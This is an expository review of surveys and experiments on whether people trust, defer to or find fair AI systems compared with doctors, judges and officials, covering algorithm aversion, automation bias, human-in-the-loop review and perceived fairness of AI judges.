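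Even a clear positive correlation wouldn't rule out a preference for AI. Someone who rates their trust in the government at 2 out of 7 and in AI at 3 out of 7 distrusts both, but would still choose AI if those were the only options. To measure that preference, researchers would have to ask the same people about an official and an AI making the same decision, then compare the answers of those who trust the institution with the answers of those who don't.

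People who distrust an institution may also distrust the AI it uses, because they may distrust the technology company that supplies it. *U.S. Public Opinion on the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) reported that Americans surveyed in 2018 placed relatively high trust in technology companies to manage AI. Since then, general confidence in large technology companies has dropped in Gallup's polls, from 32% in 2020 to 20% in 2026. That is lower than confidence in the medical system and only slightly higher than confidence in the criminal justice system.

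Another reason is that much distrust of government seems to be about having no say. Slachmuijlder cites a 2024 OECD survey in which 69% of people who felt they had a voice in government actions reported high or moderately high trust, compared with 22% of those who felt they had none. In the ninth round of Global Dialogues, 48.7% said one of the main things stopping them from having a say in community decisions was that their view would change nothing. Handing the decisions to software would not by itself give these people more influence.

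### Which professions still have an advantage over AI

Doctors have the clearest advantage over chatbots. In Global Dialogues, participants trusted only family doctors and public research institutions more than chatbots. For *Large Language Models in the UK* (2026), Enock and Margetts asked 2,002 UK adults in December 2025 how much they trusted six sources to give accurate information. On health, 67% trusted chatbots at least somewhat, including 18% who trusted them very much, but more people trusted experts.

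That study probably overstates trust in chatbots. About two-thirds of its participants, also recruited through Prolific, used a chatbot every week, compared with 35% of people in an Ipsos survey for the BBC that the researchers cite. Weekly users had 3.3 to 4.5 times the odds of trusting chatbots, depending on the topic, so doctors' lead over chatbots may be wider in the whole population. However, the questions were about information, and people may trust a chatbot to explain a disease without wanting it to choose the treatment.

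Judges have lost more trust than doctors, but there is little sign that people want AI to replace them. In the ninth round of Global Dialogues, which had a young, online sample, 70.6% of participants said AI should never set a criminal sentence, even if it decided more accurately than humans.

People may prefer humans even for work that supports a judge. In April 2026, the litigation firm Kolmogorov Law asked 400 Californians whom they would trust to summarise the facts and legal arguments in a business dispute accurately (*Survey Finds 73 Percent of Californians Unaware Courts Use AI*, 2026). Most (59%) chose a human law clerk, while 11% chose AI software designed for the task, 19.5% trusted both equally and 10.5% trusted neither. So about three in ten trusted the software at least as much as the clerk.

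This is weak evidence. The respondents had signed up to an online survey platform, so the stated margin of error of 4.9 points understates the uncertainty. The law firm ran the survey and published it in a press release. The survey asked whether people knew that California courts were using AI to help draft rulings, then asked whom they trusted. About 73% didn't know, and the surprise could have made them more suspicious.

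For **officials**, the evidence is more favourable to AI but also thinner. Global Dialogues participants trusted chatbots more than civil servants. For everyday administrative decisions, 45.4% would choose AI assistance and 27.2% human assistance. The Californian preference for a human clerk may not conflict with this, because the clerk works for the judge, whereas the assistance in Global Dialogues is for the citizen. People may like AI that helps them deal with an office but still object to officials using it to handle their cases. Trust also depends on the type of service. In a Japanese experiment that Biały and colleagues describe, people trusted a government chatbot less for advice on parenting than on sorting waste.

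Politicians do worst in the comparison with AI, but even here few people want to hand over power. In the ninth round, 36.6% thought AI could make better decisions for them than elected representatives, but only 3.7% wanted an AI to make community decisions on their behalf. Another 8.4% wanted a human to do so. Almost half, 49.7%, preferred to decide for themselves with an AI that helped them understand the issues. That may be practical for a neighbourhood budget, but not for decisions such as bail, which defendants cannot make for themselves.

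## Experiments with real choices: taking machine advice and choosing who decides

Someone who tells a pollster that AI would decide better than a politician loses nothing if they are wrong. Experimenters can make participants' pay depend on their choices. Usually, participants predict or estimate something, can use help from a person or a machine, and earn more if they are accurate. In other experiments, participants choose who will decide how much money they receive, which puts them closer to the position of a patient or a defendant.

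### Measuring how far people follow advice

In an advice-taking experiment, a participant makes an estimate, receives advice and then makes a final estimate. The weight of advice is the share of the distance towards the advice that the participant moves:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Suppose a participant guesses that 40 out of 100 released defendants will miss a court date. The advice is 60, and she changes her answer to 50. Her weight of advice is (50 − 40) / (60 − 40) = 0.5, so she gave her own estimate and the advice equal weight. The figure would be 0 if she had stayed at 40 and 1 if she had adopted 60.

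Researchers can test whether people treat advice from machines differently by giving everyone the same advice but telling half of them that it comes from a person and half that it comes from an algorithm. If people give the advice an average weight of 0.3 when it is labeled as a person's and 0.45 when it is labeled as an algorithm's, the difference comes from the label.

Weight of advice measures how much people rely on advice, not whether relying on it was wise. The participant who moved to 50 improved her answer if the true value is 55 and made it worse if the true value is 35, but her weight of advice is 0.5 either way. The measure also requires numerical answers, so for yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to release someone, researchers count how often people switch their answer after receiving advice.

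### Seeing an algorithm make mistakes

*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) introduced the term "algorithm aversion" for preferring a human to an algorithm that does as well or better. Participants faced an all-or-nothing choice. In the first of five studies, 361 people played business school admissions officers. They read eight facts about a past applicant, such as test scores and work experience, and predicted how the applicant had ranked among classmates. A statistical model made the same predictions from the same facts.

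Before the paid part of the study, some participants saw the model's results on 15 applicants, and some made 15 predictions and saw their own results. Others saw both, and a control group saw neither. Everyone then chose whether to be paid for their own predictions or the model's on ten new applicants, at $1 for each prediction within five percentiles of the truth.

The model was the better choice for every group. Its predictions correlated at 0.53 with the students' actual results, compared with 0.16 for the participants' predictions. Yet people who had seen the model's results were less likely to choose it than people who hadn't, even when they had seen that its predictions were more accurate than theirs. Average confidence in the model was 3.04 out of 5 in the control group and 2.63 among those who saw both sets of results. Participants' confidence in their own predictions was almost the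 same in the two groups (2.70 and 2.66), although their errors were larger than the model's.

Dietvorst and colleagues found the same pattern when people predicted how US states ranked by number of airline passengers, a task in which participants' errors were nearly twice the model's. In the smaller of two versions of that study, chance could explain the result for people who had seen the model do better, but the larger version confirmed it. In another study, participants chose between the model's predictions and a stranger's. Seeing the model err still put them off, so pride in their own judgment can't be the whole explanation, though it may be part of it, because participants were more willing to choose the model over a stranger than over themselves. A judge whom a court asks to defer to a risk score is choosing between the score and their own judgment, while a defendant is comparing the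 score with someone else's judgment.

Some loss of confidence was reasonable, because the researchers had described the model as sophisticated and it then missed by about 23 percentiles on average. But participants were wrong to respond by choosing an alternative that missed by about 27. The mistake cost them little, since over ten predictions the model would have earned them $1.78 on average and their own predictions $1.38.

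### Accepting an algorithm one can adjust

The same researchers then looked for a way to get people to use a better but imperfect model. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016), participants predicted how high school students had ranked on a maths test. They all knew that the model's predictions were off by 17.5 percentiles on average. They chose between the model and their own judgment, and some could also change the model's predictions within limits.

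| Study | Permitted changes to the model's predictions | Share who chose the model |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory, 288 people | None | 32% |
| | Replace 10 of the 20 predictions | 73% |
| | Move each by up to 10 percentiles | 76% |
| Online, 816 people | None | 47% |
| | Move each by up to 2 percentiles | 68% |
| | Move each by up to 5 percentiles | 71% |
| | Move each by up to 10 percentiles | 71% |

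Almost as many people chose to use the model when they could move each prediction by up to two percentiles as when they could move it by up to ten. Those with a limit of ten moved the predictions by five on average, and those with a limit of two moved them by 1.3. Both groups made smaller errors than the participants who couldn't change the predictions, because more of them used the model.

This is encouraging for anyone who wants officials to use an accurate tool, and it may help explain why Gallup's respondents were comfortable with AI making medical decisions that a doctor could override. But people accepted the model in return for the power to adjust its predictions by two percentiles, which is too little to correct a serious mistake, such as a prediction that is off by 30. An institution could probably win over its staff with a right to override that changes very little, so their willingness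 to work with a system is poor evidence that they control it.

Another group in the laboratory study saw the model's prediction first and could then enter any number they liked, which is the arrangement closest to AI that only advises. Their answers differed from the model's by 8.2 percentiles on average, compared with 18.7 for participants who couldn't adjust the model and made their own predictions without seeing it. Advice that arrives before a person has formed an opinion can evidently influence the answer a good deal, even when the person is free to ignore it. That influence was useful in this study because the model predicted better than the participants.

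### Why other experiments found the opposite

*Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) challenged the idea that people generally prefer human judgment. Its six experiments measured how much weight ordinary people gave to advice. They gave it more weight when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than a person, even though they didn't know how the algorithm worked. They also gave too little weight to advice in general.

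Researchers have since pooled many such experiments to see which pattern is more common, but the findings do not contradict each other. Logg and colleagues compared human and algorithmic advisers, and participants could combine the advice with their own estimate. In the 2015 experiments on aversion, participants had to either keep their own judgment or give it up entirely. The same person can behave in both ways. If her first estimate is 40 and the advice is 60, she might move to 46 for a human adviser and to 49 for an algorithm, giving the advice a weight of 0.3 in the first case and 0.45 in the second. She prefers the algorithm to the other person, but still trusts herself more than either and might well refuse to submit 60 unchanged.

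People's choices also depend on whether they have seen the algorithm fail. Dietvorst and colleagues point out in their later paper that most participants in the 2015 experiments who knew nothing about the model's performance chose it. Aversion appeared after people had seen its errors. On this evidence, people may defer to a new tool with a good reputation more than its performance justifies, and staff may abandon a proven one after seeing a few mistakes.

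Neither result applies directly to judges and doctors. *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (Protte and Mir Djawadi, 2025) notes in its summary of earlier research that aversion to algorithms is often stronger among experts in the relevant field. The early experiments also used simple models that produced a number, and participants soon learned how far off it was. The systems that now advise professionals are more likely to make mistakes that look plausible, so researchers have become more interested in whether people notice them.

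### Catching the machine's mistakes

Automation bias means following a machine's output when other available information shows it to be wrong. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports an experiment in which 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point identified aircraft with the help of an adviser. It compares them with 702 members of the public in nine countries, all university-educated and aged 25 or under, who had done the same task in 2022.

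Participants had seven or ten seconds to look at the shape of a plane's wings and tail and decide whether it belonged to their own side or the enemy. They then received advice from an adviser that the researchers described as either an AI or a human analyst, and as either extensively tested or still in testing. The advice was right or wrong at random. Participants could keep their answer or change it.

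In the easier rounds, participants could catch bad advice by checking the plane against a guide. The cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9% of rounds and the public in 9.0%. These figures understate the problem because they are shares of all the easier rounds with AI advice, including those in which the advice was right. When the AI was wrong, cadets had an estimated 8% chance of following it and members of the public an 18% chance, after adjustment for age, sex, practice scores and knowledge of AI.

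The paper also reports that cadets and the public rejected correct AI advice about equally often, in 44.4% and 45.1% of rounds, and concludes that aversion was much more common than automation bias. This conclusion is doubtful. Only about half the rounds had correct advice, so these figures would mean people "rejected" it about nine times in ten. Rejecting advice meant not switching answers, so the count appears to include people whose first answer was already right.

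Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and training with AI may explain the cadets' lower rate of automation bias, but acknowledge they can't prove it. The cadets were also much better at the task, getting 77% of the practice rounds right, while the public got 52%, barely better than guessing. A person who has clearly recognised a plane has less reason to take anyone's advice. The statistical adjustment for skill relies on only five practice rounds, so it may not remove this advantage completely. The cadets also took the survey three years after the public did, when they had probably seen more of what AI gets wrong.

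Members of the public changed their answer in 12.1% of rounds with AI advice and 11.1% with advice from a human analyst. Cadets did so in 6.5% and 6.1% of rounds. Much of what looks like deference to a machine in this experiment may therefore be deference to any adviser. The description of the adviser's testing did affect the cadets, who switched in 8.5% of rounds when the adviser was described as well tested and 4.6% when it was not.

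Making a machine more accurate doesn't necessarily reduce automation bias. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, who found that people made more automation-bias errors with a constantly accurate system than with one whose accuracy varied. This is probably because people stop checking a system that is almost always right. Visible mistakes may therefore drive people away from a tool that would improve their decisions, while keeping those who still use it alert.

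Reviewing finished machine output differs somewhat from taking advice, and it resembles the arrangement in which AI decides and a person checks. In *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), 2,784 online participants checked greenhouse gas emissions figures that an AI had supposedly taken from company reports. Some participants had to supply a correction whenever they marked a figure as wrong, and this extra work made them more likely to accept wrong figures. A bonus for accuracy had no consistent effect.

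An office creates the same imbalance if a caseworker can approve the software's decision with one click but has to write a justification to overrule it. This requirement can discourage the corrections that human review is supposed to produce. Asking for reasons in both cases would remove the imbalance but use up much of the time that the software saved.

Beck and colleagues had surveyed the participants' attitudes to AI a week earlier. Sceptics caught errors more reliably than enthusiasts, and attitudes predicted performance better than demographic characteristics did. The researchers couldn't assign people to be sceptical, so sceptics may be more careful in general. Still, institutions that want staff to trust their AI may find that the staff who trust it least are the best at reviewing it. Field studies are needed to show whether experienced officials make the same errors.

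### Choosing who decides about you

In the experiments so far, participants made the decision themselves. Far fewer studies have made them subject to someone else's decision. Neuroscience News' *People Prefer AI in Fairness-Related Decisions* describes one such study, an online experiment by Chugunova and Luhan with more than 200 people from Britain and Germany. Participants earned money by completing tasks, and a decision-maker could then redistribute the earnings between two of them. Beforehand, participants voted on whether a person or an algorithm should do this, and over 60% chose the algorithm. The margin of error for a sample of about 200 is roughly seven points, so the majority is probably real, though it may be narrow.

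Participants favoured the algorithm whether or not discrimination was possible, and the researchers concluded that fear of bias did not drive the choice. Once participants knew the outcome, they found the algorithm's decisions less satisfying and less fair than those made by people.

Participants' ratings depended mainly on how much money they received and on their own idea of a fair division. They tolerated a division they disagreed with if it followed a recognisable principle, but reacted very badly if it followed none. Luhan suggests that the public may support algorithms more if algorithms become more consistent. In the meantime, an agency can't treat people's willingness to let a machine decide as a sign that they will accept its decisions. Surveys in which people say they would accept AI measure only that willingness.

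Economists have also studied the choice between human and automatic punishment. In each round of their game, four players each received 200 points and could contribute any number of them to a project that benefited the whole group. Anyone who contributed less than 200 incurred a penalty and chose whether a computer or a fifth participant would impose it. In one version, a player who contributed 100 points would lose either 95 or 150. The computer picked the amount at random, while the fifth participant could choose.

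Rule-breakers preferred the computer when the size of the penalty was uncertain and their violation was serious. This does not necessarily mean that they trusted its judgment, because in the version with two penalties it picked one at random, with equal probability. A human judge might choose the harsher penalty for a player who had contributed nothing. Defendants with a bad record could have a similar reason to prefer a machine, if they thought a judge would dislike them.

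Players generally rated human and automatic penalties as equally fair, but they rated the milder penalty as fairer when a human judge chose it. The computer could impose that penalty only by chance, so players seem to have valued the judge's decision to be lenient as well as the points it saved them. The participants who acted as judges were usually reluctant to let the computer decide, but became more willing when the rules gave them no choice of penalty.

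The choice of decision-maker can also affect what people tell an institution. In the auditor experiment by Protte and Mir Djawadi, 170 students in Germany each drew a numbered card in private and reported the number. One student per session won €15 for each point reported, up to €90. Nearly all the cards were 2s, so an honest winner would usually get €30. An auditor might check the winner's card and could reduce the prize if the report was too high. A winner who drew a 2 and reported a 6 had a 60% chance of keeping €90 and a 40% chance of getting only €15. The average was €60, twice the €30 for reporting the 2 honestly.

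The auditor was either the experimenter or an algorithm, and both followed the same rules. Only some groups of students knew these rules in advance.

| Auditor | Honest | Exaggerated, but below 6 | Reported a 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human, known rules | 52% | 35% | 13% |
| Algorithm, known rules | 51% | 39% | 10% |
| Human, hidden rules | 61% | 19% | 21% |
| Algorithm, hidden rules | 42% | 11% | 47% |

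When students knew the rules, whether an algorithm or a human checked their claims made almost no difference. When the rules were hidden, almost half claimed the maximum from the algorithm, compared with about a fifth from the human. The share of students who lied at all did not clearly differ between the groups, so combining a machine with hidden rules seems mainly to have made the lies bigger.

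Protte and Mir Djawadi think that a false report to a person feels like lying, whereas a false report to a machine whose workings haven't been explained feels more like gambling, but they did not test this directly. The comparison under hidden rules is also fragile. It involves only 17 students who lied to the human and 22 who lied to the algorithm, and the difference in the size of their lies was barely statistically significant. Tax and benefit offices may keep their checking rules secret so that people can't get around them. If the difference holds up, that secrecy might encourage larger false claims when people know that software does the checking.

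### Small payments and serious decisions

The amounts at stake in these experiments were small. Choosing the worse forecaster in the first aversion study cost people about 40 cents. The two penalties in the punishment game differed by 55 points, or about €2. The auditor experiment offered a larger prize, but only about one student in 17 won it. The cadets received a little course credit for taking part, regardless of how many planes they got wrong.

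Higher stakes could make people more or less willing to choose a machine. A patient choosing between a surgeon and a more accurate machine has a much stronger reason to care about accuracy than someone who might gain 40 cents in a forecasting game. But the patient may also worry about being the unusual case that the machine handles badly, or want someone who would have to explain a failed operation to the family. These concerns hardly arise in the game. The experiments therefore can't show how many people would choose a machine for surgery, or whether the share would be higher or lower than in the laboratory.

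The losses also differ in kind. In the auditor experiment, even a winner whom the auditor caught lying left with more money than they had brought. Someone who goes to prison or suffers a surgical error loses something they already had, and compensation can't give back the time or fully restore their health. People may judge a decision-maker by its average performance when they can earn the money back in the next round, but by its worst mistakes when those are irreversible.

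Participants in the forecasting experiments bore the consequences of their own choices. When a judge ignores a good risk score, the defendant may be jailed as a result, yet has no say in whether the judge uses the score. Judges do risk public blame if someone they release commits a crime, a pressure that Albright believes affected decisions in Kentucky. No participant in these experiments faced comparable pressure. We also can't tell from games in which people chose their punisher how they would respond if a court assigned them to a machine.

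Forecasting tasks also have a correct answer, which the researchers could reveal within seconds. Seeing only 15 of these answers turned many people away from a better model. A judge never learns what the defendants she jailed would have done, so even after years of using a risk tool, she would see its mistakes only among the defendants she released.

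## Experiments on how fair people find AI judges and officials

Nobody can check most court rulings against a correct answer, so courts depend on people accepting how the rulings are made. Psychologists have found that people obey the law partly because they consider its procedures fair, and that litigants who think the process was fair are more likely to accept the result. If people consider an AI judge unfair, they could therefore be less willing to accept its rulings, even good ones. Researchers use vignette experiments to test whether people consider AI judges unfair.

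### One bail ruling, two judges

*Having Your Day in Robot Court* (Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia, 2022) reports the most detailed of these experiments. In one story, police stop 25-year-old John Smith and find four pounds of marijuana in his car. He is his family's only earner, and he asks for bail. By law, the decision should depend mainly on whether he might flee or commit another offence before his trial. The court refuses bail.

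Half the participants read that very experienced judges decide on bail in John's state and predict both risks very accurately. The other half read that a machine-learning algorithm decides, and that it also predicts both risks very accurately. The facts and the ruling are the same for both groups. Participants then rate how far they agree that the procedure was fair, from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 7 ("strongly agree").

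Each participant reads only one version, chosen at random. The two groups should therefore be alike on average, so any clear difference between their ratings comes from the change of decision-maker. Because participants don't see the other version, they can't guess that the researchers are comparing a person with a machine and adjust their answers to look open-minded.

The design also means that neither a lower rating for the algorithm nor an equal one is evidence of how well algorithms decide. The ruling is the same in both versions, and participants know only what the researchers tell them about the decision-maker's accuracy.

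### How large the fairness gap is

In September 2020, Chen and colleagues recruited 1,710 Americans through a service that matches its samples to the US population by age, gender, race and politics. They used two cases besides the bail case. In one, an arbitrator refuses John a refund for a $2,500 camera. In the other, he gets the maximum sentence of 15 years for manslaughter. The averages below are calculated from the coefficients they report.

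| Case | Human decides | AI decides | Fairness gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refund for a camera | 3.59 | 3.24 | −0.35 |
| Bail | 4.63 | 4.22 | −0.41 |
| Sentence for manslaughter | 4.97 | 4.42 | −0.56 |

Across all three cases, the gap was 0.47 points. In March 2021, the researchers repeated the bail case with 5,086 new participants and found a gap of 0.58. Their standard errors imply a Cohen's d of about −0.24 in the first study and −0.33 in the second. These effects are fairly small, so many people rate the AI judge as highly as others rate the human.

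The type of case made a larger difference than the type of judge. People rated an algorithm that imposed 15 years in prison as fairer than a human arbitrator who refused a refund. They may have thought that John deserved his money back, or distrusted an arbitration process that the retailer had written into its terms of sale. The question was about the procedure, but the answers probably also reflect what people thought of the outcome.

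The gap looks widest for sentencing, which calls for moral judgment as well as prediction. Chen and colleagues found no statistically clear difference between the cases, and they take this as a sign that AI judges are at no particular disadvantage in serious cases. The estimate is too imprecise to support that conclusion. The true gap could be about 0.65 points wider for sentencing than for refunds, or 0.25 points narrower.

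Yalcin and colleagues (2023), in *Perceptions of Justice By Algorithms*, asked about trust instead of fairness. Participants imagined going to a local court for a divorce, with either a human or an algorithm as the judge. Across two experiments with 1,822 people, participants acknowledged that the algorithm would be cheaper and faster, which are the usual reasons courts want AI. They still trusted the human judge more and were more willing to take a case to a court where a human would decide. The researchers found the same result when they pooled their own experiments, which had 3,039 participants in total.

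A low rating for one decision may not damage a court's general standing. *Public Perceptions of Judges’ Use of AI Tools in Courtroom Decision-Making* (2025) measures the two separately, with one question about the legitimacy of how a judge decides and six about judges as a group. Chen and colleagues asked only about the procedure in John's case. Their results make it plausible that AI judges would weaken obedience to the law, but the study didn't test this.

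### A hearing and a flowchart

Chen and colleagues also varied two features of the procedure. Some participants read that John had a hearing, while others read that he had none and that the court decided from the case file. When an algorithm was the judge, the hearing involved speaking to a computer that transcribed his words so that the algorithm could assess his credibility and emotions.

The second feature was whether anyone could follow the reasoning. In the understandable version, the judge or algorithm went through the factors with a flowchart, so John could see how much each one counted and what would have changed the result. In the other version, the reasoning was rigorous but too complex to describe in simple terms.

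In the second study, a hearing raised fairness ratings by 0.29 points on average, and understandable reasoning raised them by 0.30. About a fifth of participants could not correctly recall whether John had received a hearing, so the effect of a hearing may be larger among people who read carefully.

| Procedure in the bail case | Human decides | AI decides |
|---|---|---|
| No hearing | 4.59 | 4.08 |
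| Hearing | 4.95 | 4.30 |
| Reasoning too complex to follow | 4.60 | 4.06 |
| Understandable reasoning | 4.94 | 4.32 |

A hearing improved participants' fairness ratings of the AI judge about as much as those of the human judge, so neither feature narrows the gap between a human and an AI that follow the same procedure. The gap was 0.65 points with a hearing and 0.52 without one, a difference that could be due to chance.

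The gap closes only when the AI offers something the human doesn't, which Chen and colleagues call "algorithmic offsetting", and one improvement isn't enough. An AI judge that held a hearing scored 4.30, below the 4.59 of a human judge who held none. If the effects of a hearing and understandable reasoning add up, an AI judge with both would score about 4.4, the same as a human judge with neither.

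Comparing AI hearings with human decisions made without a hearing is fairly realistic. Kentucky's judges, for example, set bail after a telephone call in which the defendant takes no part. Software might be able to hear every defendant at little cost, while a court would need many more judges to do so. But participants rated hearings before human judges higher than any AI procedure, so the case for AI hearings depends on whether courts can afford human ones.

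The flowchart is harder to apply to current systems. It describes a fixed set of questions, much like the twelve in Kentucky's old risk tool. A language model can write a clear explanation of a ruling, but a reader can't use that explanation to work out how the ruling would have changed if one fact had been different.

### Why people rate the human higher

The obvious explanation for the fairness gap is that only a human can listen and understand. To test this, Chen and colleagues also asked participants in the bail study how often the decision-maker was right, whether it had considered all the relevant facts, whether it had understood John's perspective, and whether John felt he had a good chance to make his case. They then used mediation analysis, a statistical method, to estimate how much of the gap would disappear if people had the same belief about the human and the AI.

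Beliefs about accuracy accounted for 29% of the gap, beliefs about thoroughness for 27%, understanding John's perspective for 12%, and having a voice for only 2%. Chen and colleagues conclude that people's doubts are mostly about competence, and that the gap may shrink or vanish as evidence of algorithms' accuracy grows.

This conclusion is tentative because the researchers could randomly assign the type of judge but not participants' beliefs about it. Participants also rated fairness before answering the other questions, so someone who had just called the algorithm unfair may have rated its accuracy low to be consistent. In that case, the low accuracy rating would be a result of the unfairness rating and not its cause.

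Whether John got to speak depended on whether he had a hearing, and equal shares of the human and AI groups read that he had one. Voice could therefore differ little between the groups, so it could hardly explain a gap between them. The figure for voice is not evidence that people are indifferent to being heard, and the benefit of a hearing suggests that they do care.

Participants had also read that the algorithm was highly accurate, in the same words used to describe the judge, but some evidently didn't believe it. If a court publishes its software's accuracy, people may doubt that too, at least until they have seen the software in use. Even if the four shares can be added together, they leave about 30% of the gap unexplained.

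### When a person stays involved

Chen and colleagues compared only a human alone with an AI alone, but almost all rules that courts and agencies are considering would keep a person involved. In *AI, Human, and Hybrid Judges*, Demir, Rose and colleagues (2026) asked 264 people to rate a legal decision that supposedly came from a human, an AI or both together. People rated the AI's decision as less fair, both in how it was reached and in how it treated the person concerned. They rated the joint decision much like the human's.

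This supports the idea that keeping a human in the process restores its perceived fairness, but the sample was small. If the three groups were equal in size, each had 88 people, and an experiment of that size would miss a real difference of 0.3 standard deviations, roughly the whole fairness gap in the bail study, about half the time. The experiment also tested only one kind of joint decision, so it can't show whether the human's share of the work matters.

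For *Fair Governance with Humans and Machines* (2022), Hermstrüwer and Langenbach of the Max Planck Institute for Research on Collective Goods recruited 1,598 Americans through MTurk, a website for paid online tasks. Participants read about police choosing areas in which to search everyone for weapons, a school board admitting students according to their chances of graduating, and an immigration officer placing refugees where they are likely to find work. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of four decision-making arrangements, which stayed the same across the three stories. Participants rated the fairness of the procedure from 1 to 7 without learning the outcome.

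| Arrangement | Police searches | School admissions | Refugee placement | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human alone | 4.51 | 5.15 | 5.00 | 4.89 |
| Algorithm advises, and the human always analyses the case too | 5.02 | 5.29 | 5.29 | 5.20 |
| Algorithm usually settles it, and the human sometimes analyses the case | 4.74 | 4.86 | 4.94 | 4.84 |
| Algorithm alone | 4.50 | 4.70 | 4.71 | 4.64 |

Participants gave the highest rating to an official who studies every case and also has the algorithm's analysis. On average, they rated this arrangement about 0.2 standard deviations higher than a human alone. In school admissions, the two ratings were too close to tell apart.

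The third arrangement is close to AI that decides with human review. On average, people rated it about the same as a human alone, which Hermstrüwer and Langenbach take as a sign that people will accept a moderate amount of delegation. But in school admissions, people rated occasional analysis clearly below a human alone. In policing and refugee placement, they didn't rate it clearly above leaving everything to the algorithm.

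In both mixed arrangements, the official could overrule the algorithm, so the 0.36-point difference between them comes from how often the official examines the case. Gallup didn't tell its respondents how often the overriding doctor would look at a case, although this information affects people's answers.

For an agency, this creates a conflict between fairness and saving work. The arrangement people like best saves no work, because the official analyses every case in full and also reads the algorithm's analysis. To save work, the agency would have to use the arrangement in which nobody studies the files of most people affected by a decision.

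Beliefs about accuracy played a different part here than in the bail study. Participants thought the official and the algorithm working together would be the most accurate, which explained much of why they rated this arrangement as fairer than the human alone. But they rated the algorithm alone as less fair than the human alone even though they thought the two were about equally accurate, so doubts about competence can't explain that gap. The results may differ because participants in the bail study read about a man who had just lost, which may have made them suspect a mistake.

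Earlier experiments on AI that only advises also had mixed results. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach describe a study by Simmons in which 600 people found a judge's bail decisions equally fair with and without help from a computer program. In several studies by Wang, people preferred other expert procedures to the use of an algorithm in bail decisions. In most of these experiments, human involvement seems to restore most of the lost perceived fairness, but a court can't assume that people will find its decisions just as fair if it uses an advisory tool.

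### The decision, and the person who would otherwise make it

In the Max Planck study, police officers were the exception. People rated an officer who chose the search areas alone no higher than an algorithm that did so alone. Adding the algorithm's analysis raised the officer's rating by half a point. The machine seems to have made the human's decision more acceptable, although people usually assume the effect runs the other way. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach suggest that people had lost trust in the police after repeated abuses, such as the murder of George Floyd in 2020.

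Race may affect this comparison. In an experiment by Miller and Keiser, summarised by Hermstrüwer and Langenbach, Black participants preferred red-light cameras to a police officer for traffic enforcement after seeing a picture suggesting that the local force had too few Black officers. This looks more like a reaction to a particular police force than enthusiasm for machines.

In the Max Planck study, Black participants gave higher fairness ratings, largely because they expected the procedures to be more accurate. They rated expected accuracy at 5.65 on average on a scale from 1 to 7, compared with 4.75 for everyone else. But these averages cover all four arrangements, including the human alone, and the difference was smaller for the algorithm alone (5.34 to 4.68). So the results don't show that Black Americans prefer machines to officials. The participants were online workers, 63% of them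 men, and few were over 55.

Experiments on other kinds of decisions have found no consistent fairness gap between humans and algorithms. *Algorithms in the court* notes that some researchers found that people consider algorithms less fair because they think algorithms lack intuition, while others found that the difference depends on the task. In an experiment by Nagtegaal, public employees considered a human fairer for complex tasks that are hard to put into numbers, and an algorithm fairer for simple ones. They rated a combination of the two in between, though not clearly less fair than the human.

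Hermstrüwer and Langenbach cite a Dutch study by Araujo and colleagues in which people considered automated decisions fairer than human ones when the consequences were severe, as in a decision to bring criminal charges. This conflicts with the reasoning above, which implies that people should oppose algorithms most in the gravest cases. Perhaps people worry more about an official's prejudice when more is at stake. Seriousness and complexity often go together in real cases, but they seem to have opposite effects on people's opinions of algorithms.

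Admissions studies also conflict. The Max Planck participants preferred a school board to an algorithm, but university students surveyed by Marcinkowski and colleagues considered an algorithm fairer and less biased than a human committee. The students had been through admissions themselves, which might have made them more aware of how a committee can go wrong.

Most of the research on legal decisions concerns criminal justice. The nearest study to asylum is about refugee placement, which determines where a refugee should live, not whether the person may stay in the country. Refusing someone protection is a far graver decision, so the small gap found for placement may not apply to it. On welfare, Albach and Wright asked people which facts an algorithm may fairly use in decisions on unemployment aid and child protection. People cared most about whether a fact made the decision more accurate.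 The study doesn't show whether they would prefer a caseworker to an algorithm.

The gap in perceived fairness between human and AI judges may be smaller when people rate the punishment instead of the procedure. Grolleau, Mungan and Mzoughi (2024), in *Perceptions of Justice*, told participants about two cases in which either a judge or an AI program had set the punishment. A dog owner got two hours of community service for leaving the dog's waste on a public road, and a person who started a fire that destroyed ten hectares of forest got a year in prison. The average fairness rating was 5.16 out of 7 for the judge's punishments and 5.01 for the AI's. Participants also thought the AI's punishment would deter others more than the judge's in the dog case, but not in the fire case.

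A person can accept two hours of cleaning as a fair penalty and still object to how the court reached it, so these ratings don't contradict the bail study. They are also weak evidence that there is no gap, because students recruited the 209 participants from their friends, family and fellow students, and a sample of that size could easily miss a gap of half a point.

### Jurors who hear from a judge and an AI

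Yalcin and colleagues found that people trusted algorithmic judges least in emotionally complex cases, such as a version of the divorce story in which the partner had mental health problems. If people believe that an AI can't understand such circumstances, they should be more willing to follow a human judge than an AI when these circumstances matter most.

*Judges versus artificial intelligence in juror decision-making in criminal trials* (Watamura, Liu and Ioku, 2025) tested this in Japan, where ordinary citizens sit with professional judges and help decide the sentence. In the first experiment, 1,735 people read about a woman who had strangled her husband in his sleep. In one version he had regularly beaten her, and in the other she was tired of his chronic illness. The second, with 1,731 people, involved a man who had killed his mother, either because she was dying of cancer and wanted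 to die or because she was pressing him to leave the house.

Participants then read two opposing recommendations. For half of them, the judge favoured prison and the AI favoured a suspended sentence, and for the other half it was the other way round. They gave their own view on a scale from 1 (suspended sentence) to 8 (prison).

The circumstances made a large difference. The woman who had suffered violence got an average of 3.43 and the other woman 5.20, and in the second experiment the averages were 3.64 and 5.98. But it made no clear difference whether the judge or the AI had recommended prison, even in the cases that called for compassion. Watamura and colleagues conclude that people gave the two recommendations equal weight.

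The results would have looked the same if participants had ignored both recommendations and judged the story for themselves, because the judge and the AI always disagreed and no group decided without their advice. The experiment does show that people didn't side with the human judge against the AI, but it can't show whether either recommendation influenced them.

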